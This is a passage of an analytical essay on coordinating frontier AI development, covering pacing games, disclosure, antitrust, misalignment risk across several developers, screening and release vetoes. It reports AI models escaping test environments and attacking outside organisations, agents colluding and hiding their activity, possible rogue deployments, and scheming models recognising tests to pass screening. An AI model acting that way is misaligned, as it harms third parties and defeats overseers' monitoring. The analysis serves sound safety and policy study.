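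A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders report on its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from an organization such as METR could work inside the companies and track their internal research.

### Doubts about the rival

A developer that can see a rival's progress may still not slow down if it doubts that the rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* deals with this problem in a simpler model, in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing more capable AI systems, not from using existing ones.

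Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both know they are rational. At some stage of development, either firm would choose to stop if it saw the other stop. Both can work this out in advance, so neither goes past that stage. The argument also holds for more than two firms.

Even then, competing firms can develop the technology further than a monopolist would. With one set of the paper's numbers, a firm whose rival never got started stops after about 1.9 units of development, while two active rivals may go on to about 3.5. A single project would keep the advantage of stopping earlier even if rival developers could see everything the others did.

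If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped first falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster from its rival's continued work. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms might still manage to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

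- With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- With moderate trust, two rational firms might stop immediately or might race forever.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited. If the odds of rationality are twice the level at which high trust begins, that chance is at most one in four.

When firms trust each other moderately, faster news that a rival has stopped can make matters worse. In the paper's numerical example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than 2.3 time units on average, both may be willing to stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop. If it takes less than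 0.56 units, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon know and follow.

Such limited trust is enough here only because the example is extreme. A firm that races can expect a disaster within about one time unit, and a safe joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The harm from faster news also depends on assuming that a firm cannot restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has slowed down can speed up again, and faster news never makes pacing harder.

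### What developers would have to disclose

To have this kind of assurance, each developer has to know how fast the others are advancing, including with unreleased models, and find out early enough to respond. An agreement to share information only about accidents would not give them that information.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for research to make its models more capable, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. After a slowdown, capability research would fall to 19 percent and service to customers would rise to 51 percent. Rivals could see from these figures that a company had slowed down without learning how its models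 work. But the figures are an imperfect measure of speed, because a company that finds a more efficient method can advance faster with the same share of computing power.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would also have companies publish the gap between their internal and released models, and how much of their research is done by AI. Companies now disclose most of this voluntarily or not at all. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the company Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident.

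In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes to address the problem of checking by giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, as some bank supervisors have. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

The agreement developers already have is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. One company can now warn the others about a new way around safety filters before criminals try it on them. But the agreement is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast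 members develop AI. A company that is warned about a dangerous skill in a rival's model also still doesn't know whether that rival has slowed down.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

The US nuclear power industry went much further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant, grades it and spreads lessons from mistakes. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the heads of the other utilities how each plant compares, so a badly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

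The utilities had strong reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also made every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance covered. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and charged utilities higher premiums if INPO graded them poorly.

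INPO still needed a regulator behind it, since peer pressure worked better once the government had shown that it would act. INPO's inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board how badly management had failed, and the top executives left.

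AI developers share one of these motives, because a catastrophe at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility did not lose customers by helping another run its reactor safely. INPO also asked its members to operate plants carefully, not to build fewer of them. It is a good precedent for inspections and sharing incident reports, but a much weaker one for a joint slowdown among competitors.

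### What antitrust law allows

An agreement that reassures rivals may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually condemn price-fixing and limits on output without hearing a justification. An agreement to stop developing new products closely resembles a limit on output.

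Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves:

| Form of the pause | Legal position, according to Felstead |
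|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with one another | High risk that a court condemns it outright |

The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

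Courts may not accept safety as a defense, either. The Supreme Court rejected it in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

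Developers face less antitrust risk when they exchange technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The law on joint safety research is less settled. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead urged the two agencies to confirm that they would judge such research by the rule of reason. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), notes that Anthropic had already asked for guidance on permissible cooperation. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors.

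Disclosing figures on computing power could create antitrust problems, because authorities distrust exchanges of information that help competitors predict one another's output. A developer needs that kind of information about its rivals before it slows down. Publishing the figures, or giving them only to an auditor, would probably be safer than sending them to rivals.

An act of Congress would remove most of the difficulty, because developers required by law to stop at certain capability thresholds would be complying with the law rather than conspiring. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's support.

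### Calls for a slowdown, and one small delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

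IFP examined their case and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore proposed conditional pacing, in which the government and industry would agree in advance on thresholds beyond which automated research is too risky. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses for society, or new uses of existing AI.

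A plan to slow down only at a set threshold may be easier to agree on, since a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect never to reach it. IFP does not think the present situation justifies a slowdown. But it considers pacing AI development impossible without a trusted state authority, and it wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

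*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its own step on November 30, putting off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

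The training delay probably has a tiny direct effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Other estimates suggest that a lasting restriction could achieve more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the Project's model to study waiting periods before a company uses each new AI model in its own research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

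Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows. All these estimates come from forecasting models that nobody can yet check against experience, but in all of them, postponing a single training run does little.

A delay could also signal a company's intentions to rivals, since accepting a loss to slow down is better evidence than only praising restraint. But a delay of a few days is weak for this purpose too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes legislation with speed limits.

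OpenAI responded within hours to Anthropic's November training delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a plan for developers to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI supported this joint arrangement but did not match Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Hassabis and Elon Musk also endorsed pacing in September, but Lotz mentions no response from Google, Meta or xAI to the November delay.

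The two leading companies have each held back a training run for their own reasons and on their own schedule. Unlike the firms that pace themselves in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, neither made its restraint depend on what the other did.

### Where transparency is not enough

Better information can solve the assurance problem when every important developer would slow down if the others did. Audited figures on computing power, evaluators inside the companies and an agreed starting date would help. Governments would mainly have to make the arrangement legal.

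Information does not help if a developer would still rather race once it knows that its rivals have slowed down. It may value the lead more than it fears the danger, or not believe in the danger at all. In the payoff table, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for racing would change its choice. Racing past a slower rival would then be worth less than 3 in the dilemma, and racing alongside a racing rival would be worth less than 0. Slowing down would become the better choice in both games, whatever the rival did. The developers could not rely on one another to impose this penalty, because their main threat is to race as well, which punishes everyone.

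The need for an enforcer also grows with the number of developers. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of never stopping, a developer that stops has a 10 percent chance of doing so in vain when it has one rival, and a 34 percent chance when it has four. A regulator that could stop any developer that refused would remove this risk without creating a monopoly.

That regulator's power would end at the border, although a domestic slowdown might have some effect abroad. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable.

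## Do more developers mean more chances of a misaligned AI?

A slowdown gives developers more time for safety research, but each still trains its own models, and any of those models might be misaligned. A reader made this the main objection in a reply to Davidson and Hadshar's case against centralization. In the reader's version of Bostrom's urn, building an AGI means drawing a ball from an urn of possible AIs, some aligned and some misaligned. Alignment research improves the mix, and racing worsens it because developers cut corners. But even if nobody raced, several projects would draw more balls than one. The reader wanted a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each ball, use any aligned AI to improve the mix, and draw again only when they are confident about the next ball.

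### The arithmetic of the urn

Let p be the chance that a developer's model is misaligned, so that it is aligned with probability 1 − p. If n developers each draw once and independently, all their models are aligned with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is misaligned is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5 percent, the result is 14.3 percent for three developers, 22.6 percent for five, as in the earlier example, and 40.1 percent for ten. The 5 percent is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true value of p.

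The formula assumes that the developers fail independently, but they use similar methods and overlapping data, so a flaw in something they all use could affect every one of them. Suppose half of each developer's 5 percent risk comes from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, each with a probability of about 2.5 percent. All five models are aligned only if neither the shared cause nor any of the five separate ones occurs, so the chance of at least one misaligned model is 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14 percent. If the whole risk is shared, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for a single project, but any failure would affect all five developers.

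Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four each have a 2 percent risk of building a misaligned AI and the fifth has a 17 percent risk, the average is still 5 percent and the total is about 23 percent. Closing one of the careful developers would lower the total only to 22 percent. A standard that brought the careless developer's risk down to 2 percent would lower the total to less than 10 percent without closing any developer.

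Five developers that each have a 1 percent risk of building a misaligned AI are about as safe as one project with a 5 percent risk. A single project's risk could be lower than 5 percent, because without rivals it could work more slowly and safely. It could also be higher if the US government put someone in charge who ignored the dangers, as one participant in the discussion feared it would.

### A single project draws more than once

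Each time a developer trains a new kind of model, there is another chance that the model will be misaligned. Extra copies of a finished model don't add new chances, because they all come from the same training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of nine OpenAI models between August 2024 and June 2026.

If each new model had an independent 5 percent chance of being misaligned, a single project that trained five models would face the same 22.6 percent chance of at least one misaligned model as five developers that trained one each. If five developers trained five models each, the chance would be 72 percent. These figures are probably too high, since a developer reuses methods that worked and learns from those that didn't. But the risk per model may rise as models become more capable.

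A monopoly would probably train new kinds of models less often, since no competitor would be pushing it to replace its model every few months. It would then have fewer chances to produce a misaligned AI. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by rationing training runs. If five developers each train one new kind of model in a given period, together they have no more chances to produce a misaligned AI than a monopoly that trains five.

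### Do different developers' models fail alike?

The most extensive evidence on shared failures concerns ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they checked whether the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

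More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer, but on the larger one, a shared developer or architecture mattered more. Frontier developers all make highly accurate models, so their models may be less diverse than you would expect from the number of companies.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro's description of the three as a single oracle with some noise probably overstates their similarity, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome and all three models face the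 same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

Models seem to differ more in their values. Researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic and their collaborators wrote more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. This is some reason to treat each new model as a new chance of misalignment, even when an experienced developer trains it.

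Wrong answers and unusual value judgments are very different from dangerous goals. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 are closer to the danger in the urn argument. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that nobody had instructed OpenAI's models to carry out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several of its models had broken into three outside organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, both companies' incidents arose in the same way, with a model continuing to pursue its task after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

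When the UK AI Security Institute tested both companies' models, Anthropic's misbehaved more often. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute contained the activity and found no resulting harm.

The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor guide to how often its models go wrong. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September under a new transparency policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 incidents from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI post, but the difference may only reflect that Anthropic published more. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

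In most of these cases the models overreached to finish a task, and nobody has shown that they had hidden long-term plans. But two rival developers had the same kind of failure within months of each other, which suggests that developers share a good part of the risk. If so, the illustrative figure for five developers is well below 22.6 percent, though probably above 5 percent.

### Screening each draw

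A common rule cannot prevent several developers from creating several chances of a misaligned model, but it can require each developer to test its model for misalignment before using it. If the tests catch a fraction s of misaligned models, the probability p that a given developer uses a misaligned model falls to (1 − s)p. The table assumes that p = 5 percent and that each developer's chance of misalignment is independent of the others'.

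| Screening before use | Single project | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 22.6% |
| Catches 80% of misaligned models | 1% | 4.9% |
| Catches 96% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Catches 80%, except that half of misaligned models recognize the tests and always pass | 3% | 14.1% |

Good screening would therefore make five developers about as safe as one unscreened project. But a government that could screen five developers could also screen a single project, which would then be about five times as safe as the five developers together. A rule on pace works equally well for any number of developers, but under screening the danger still grows with their number, even if all of them obey. With equal screening, the single project loses this advantage only if its own p is much higher or the developers' failures are mostly shared.

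The calculation also assumes that when a model fails, the developer discards it or fixes the underlying fault. The developer may instead keep training the model until it passes, which could remove the warning signs without fixing the fault. METR therefore recommends investigating whether training has suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

Developers would also have to screen models early. One of the models that escaped in July was still unreleased, and the escape happened during a test, so a check just before public release would have come too late. The test environment has to be secure enough to contain a model that fails the screening.

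### When models recognize the test

A scheming AI, one that hides its real goals until it can act on them, has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Screening may therefore be least likely to catch the most dangerous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it very unlikely that the models it covers have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally. But it lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

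In the last row of the table, half of the misaligned models recognize the tests. Screening has an 80 percent chance of catching each of the others, so it catches only 40 percent overall. Adding a second test of the same kind would lower the risk for five developers only from 14 to 12 percent, because models that recognize one test would also recognize the other. Two independent tests that each catch 80 percent of misaligned models would together catch 96 percent.

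Inspectors therefore need evidence that a model cannot fake by behaving well during tests. The essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. It proposes that outsiders also examine earlier versions of the model, the data and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. These records could show that a model used to cheat openly and stopped only after the developer began penalizing the cheating its monitors caught. A single project could also open its records to outsiders, but it would have no competitors with experience building frontier models to help interpret them.

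### Developers as one another's examiners

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both relaxed some of their own models' safeguards for the tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes confirmed users' delusions. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

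OpenAI (2025) found the lowest rates of scheming in its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Anthropic's larger Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it could not. Every model also handled particular scenarios especially badly, so a developer that tested only for its own models' usual faults might miss faults in a rival's models.

Rivals can contribute tests that a developer hasn't thought of. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing, and OpenAI found these unfamiliar scenarios useful. But OpenAI also warned that the results came from deliberately difficult situations and did not measure how often models misbehave in real use. Testers had found some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, which probably made Claude look better. The public was already using all these models, so the exercise could not have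 kept a dangerous one out of use.

Rivals' tests are also less independent than they look if AI models do the grading. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Judges often overrated models from their own company even more. A competitor's model is therefore a better judge than a developer's own, but two competitors' tests will probably catch less than the 96 percent that independent tests would.

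An independent organization can examine several developers before release. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

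Any of the companies could have dropped out without the public learning of it, and METR let them remove confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had even less evidence to draw on, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A screening rule would need to give examiners a right of access, perhaps as a condition of a license.

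### Is one misaligned AI enough?

The urn argument concerns the number of misaligned AIs, but how much that number matters depends on what happens after one is drawn. The reader who proposed the argument thinks attackers have the advantage, so one misaligned AI could be enough. People die easily and care about their families, so an AI might gain control by threatening a small number of people. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favor attackers. The reader would not expect an aligned AI's three-month head start over a misaligned one to help much. The defenses the reader thinks would work, such as controlling who uses advanced computing infrastructure, look a lot like centralization.

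The July attack gives some support to the opposing view, that powerful aligned systems would make a misaligned one less dangerous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial frontier models had refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. If one project had supplied the only capable model, the defenders might have had no alternative.

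But these defenses were slow and incomplete. OpenAI's models were loose for several days before the company noticed. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organizations Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The July attacks were also aimed only at getting the answers to a test, and an AI trying to gain power could wait longer to act and be harder to find.

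Containing a misaligned AI also depends on other AIs not failing in the same way or joining in. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose several layers of defense for a world of many interacting AI agents. They expect these to be robust enough if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, and they warn that agents may collude. Defense One (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together in the July attack and disguised what they were doing. This is a good reason not to rely on copies of a model to guard one another, but it does not show that one company's AI would help another's, because all the agents came from the same developer.

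The next table compares two extreme assumptions, with p still at 5 percent and no screening. In the middle column, one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the last column, an aligned majority can always contain the misaligned AIs, so with five developers, a catastrophe happens only if at least three of the AIs are misaligned. A single project has no other AIs to contain its own if it is misaligned.

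| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe if one misaligned AI is enough | Chance of catastrophe if an aligned majority can contain the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | 5% | 5% |
| Five developers, no shared cause | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| Five developers, half the risk shared | 14% | 2.5% |
| Five developers, all the risk shared | 5% | 5% |

If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds danger, and it is safer for their models to be alike. If a majority of aligned AIs can contain the misaligned ones, several developers are safer than one, but only to the extent that their models differ. A regulator who hopes for containment should therefore be careful about requiring every developer to use the same training method or test, because a hidden flaw in it could affect all of their models at once.

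The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose that a misaligned single project would certainly cause a catastrophe, and that the five developers' risks are independent. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 22.6 percent. For five developers to be as safe as one, the aligned AIs would have to prevent a catastrophe in about 78 percent of those cases. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, they would have to succeed in about 79 percent of the cases in which at least one AI is misaligned but the shared cause does not occur. Nobody has good evidence on whether they could.

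### Good apples and bad apples

In reply to the urn argument, Davidson argued that one good developer might save the others, just as one bad developer might ruin things for everyone. A good developer could find and share an alignment method that works for very capable AI, produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking AI, or develop safety practices that are also commercially viable. The critic put the chances that these achievements would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at about 75, 30 and 20 percent respectively.

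They disagreed more about whether one developer's success would spread to the others. The critic doubted that companies would hand valuable discoveries to their competitors. Evidence of danger might persuade a government to stop the other companies, but the critic considered that a form of centralization. Davidson expected strong evidence of scheming to make every project look for it. He also argued that a developer that could prove its AI was aligned would attract customers, who benefit directly from an AI that does what they want. The critic thought fewer than 500 people could check such a proof. Davidson answered that many others could defer to them, as people already do with complicated safety cases.

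Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The urn formula partly supports this preference. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41 percent. But a merged project would have more people and computing power than any of the five, and could assign several teams to different approaches.

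A misaligned AI can harm people everywhere without anyone's consent, while an alignment method protects only the developers that learn of it and use it. Requiring developers to share their safety methods would narrow this difference, and would help most if many developers were working on alignment.

Davidson thought that aligned AIs would matter more than misaligned ones at the capability levels of the time and for a few years afterward. The balance could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. A government that agreed might license many developers now and reduce the number allowed to train the most capable models as the danger from a single misaligned AI grew.

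## Can rules stop one developer from releasing a dangerous model?

An AI model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because a model that does exactly what its user wants will help a user who wants to break into a hospital's computers. If five developers have such a model, everyone can get it once one releases it.

### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. The unilateralist's curse arises when each member of a group can take an action alone, the action affects everyone, and each member judges its value with some error. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see that, but anyone who overestimates its value enough will go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier,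 thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. The group still acts too often, because the person with the highest estimate determines whether it acts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

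Let V be the true value of releasing a model, which is negative if the release would do more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, a developer judges a harmful release to be beneficial with probability p = 1 − F(−V). As in the urn argument, the chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this chance is 16 percent for one developer, about 50 percent for four and 58 percent for five.

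If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A regulator can do more about this problem than about the number of chances for a developer to train a misaligned model, because the risk of a mistaken release grows this way only if each developer is allowed to act on its own judgment.

### One veto for all

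Suppose every developer must get approval from the same body before releasing a model, and that body also has an independent 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous model safe. A dangerous model is then released only if both the body and at least one developer make that mistake. The chance of this is 4.1 percent with five developers and 1 percent with a single project.

The table compares these arrangements with two kinds of vote. The middle column assumes that half of each judge's 10 percent chance of error comes from a mistake all the judges share. The last column is for a beneficial model, and assumes each judge has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one.

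| Who decides | Dangerous model released, independent errors | Dangerous model released, half the error shared | Beneficial model withheld, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five developers for itself | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| Single project alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five developers and an approval body | 4.1% | 6.2% | 10% |
| Single project and an approval body | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
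| Majority vote of the five developers | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Each of the five has a veto | 0.001% | 5% | 41% |

If errors are independent, the approval body makes a dangerous release ten times less likely, whether there are five developers or one. Merging five developers into one makes it only about four times less likely. The approval body also caps the risk as the number of developers grows. With 50 developers, at least one would almost certainly want to release the dangerous model, but the chance of a release would stay just under 10 percent because the body would also have to make a mistake.

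Five developers subject to one body's veto are therefore safer than a single project that nobody can veto, but less safe than a single project subject to the same veto. To bring the risk from five developers down to 1 percent, the body would need an error rate of about 2.4 percent.

A regulator could approve fewer dangerous models by having several members judge separately. If five members each have an independent 10 percent chance of error and decide by majority, the regulator will approve a dangerous model 0.9 percent of the time. Five developers overseen by this regulator would release one about 0.35 percent of the time, less often than a single project supervised by one fallible official.

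The developers could also vote among themselves, but rivals would have a commercial reason to block one another's products. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that if only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, as well as the millions of people it may affect.

The body must also treat its refusals as final until there is new evidence, because repeated reviews could recreate the curse even without rival developers. If it reviewed the same dangerous model five times, with an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it each time, it would have a 41 percent chance of approving the model at least once.

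### When the judges make the same mistake

Shared errors reduce the risk when each developer decides for itself, because the developers tend to be wrong on the same occasions. They increase the risk when there is a veto, because the body holding it is then likely to miss what the developer missed. If the judges shared all their errors, a dangerous model would be released 10 percent of the time under every arrangement in the table, with or without a veto.

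A regulator that only reads a developer's own safety report would provide little independent checking. It needs its own tests, its own staff and direct access to the model. Even then, the regulator and the developer may rely on the same public benchmarks, or on AI graders that make similar mistakes.

Shared errors also take away most of the single project's advantage. When the judges share half of their error, five developers under an approval body release a dangerous model 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for a single project.

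### Could developers restrain themselves?

In theory, developers could avoid the curse without an approval body. Each could consider what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and be more cautious the more developers there were. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each should be, assuming that the true values of possible releases vary around zero as widely as the errors in developers' estimates. A lone developer should release whenever its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should release only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1.

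But this works only if every developer follows the same policy and knows roughly how many others could release a similar model. A company that applied it alone would lose sales and prevent few releases.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves as a group. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because AI companies would have to give up revenue as well as publications.

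### What a veto can wrongly block

A veto can also keep a beneficial model from the public. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one member of a group blocks an action instead of taking it. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. If each of five developers could veto any release, they would block 41 percent of beneficial models.

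A single project under an approval body has a milder version of this problem, withholding a beneficial model 19 percent of the time because either the project or the body may be too cautious. With five developers, at least one will almost always be willing to release a beneficial model, so only the body's 10 percent error rate matters. If dangerous and beneficial models were equally common, replacing the five developers with one would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did at least about three times as much harm as withholding a beneficial one.

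In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong to do so. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on their concession.

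An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raised the worry that a norm of conformity could make already powerful groups even more powerful. For instance, an approval body run by the leading developers might always find newcomers' models too dangerous.

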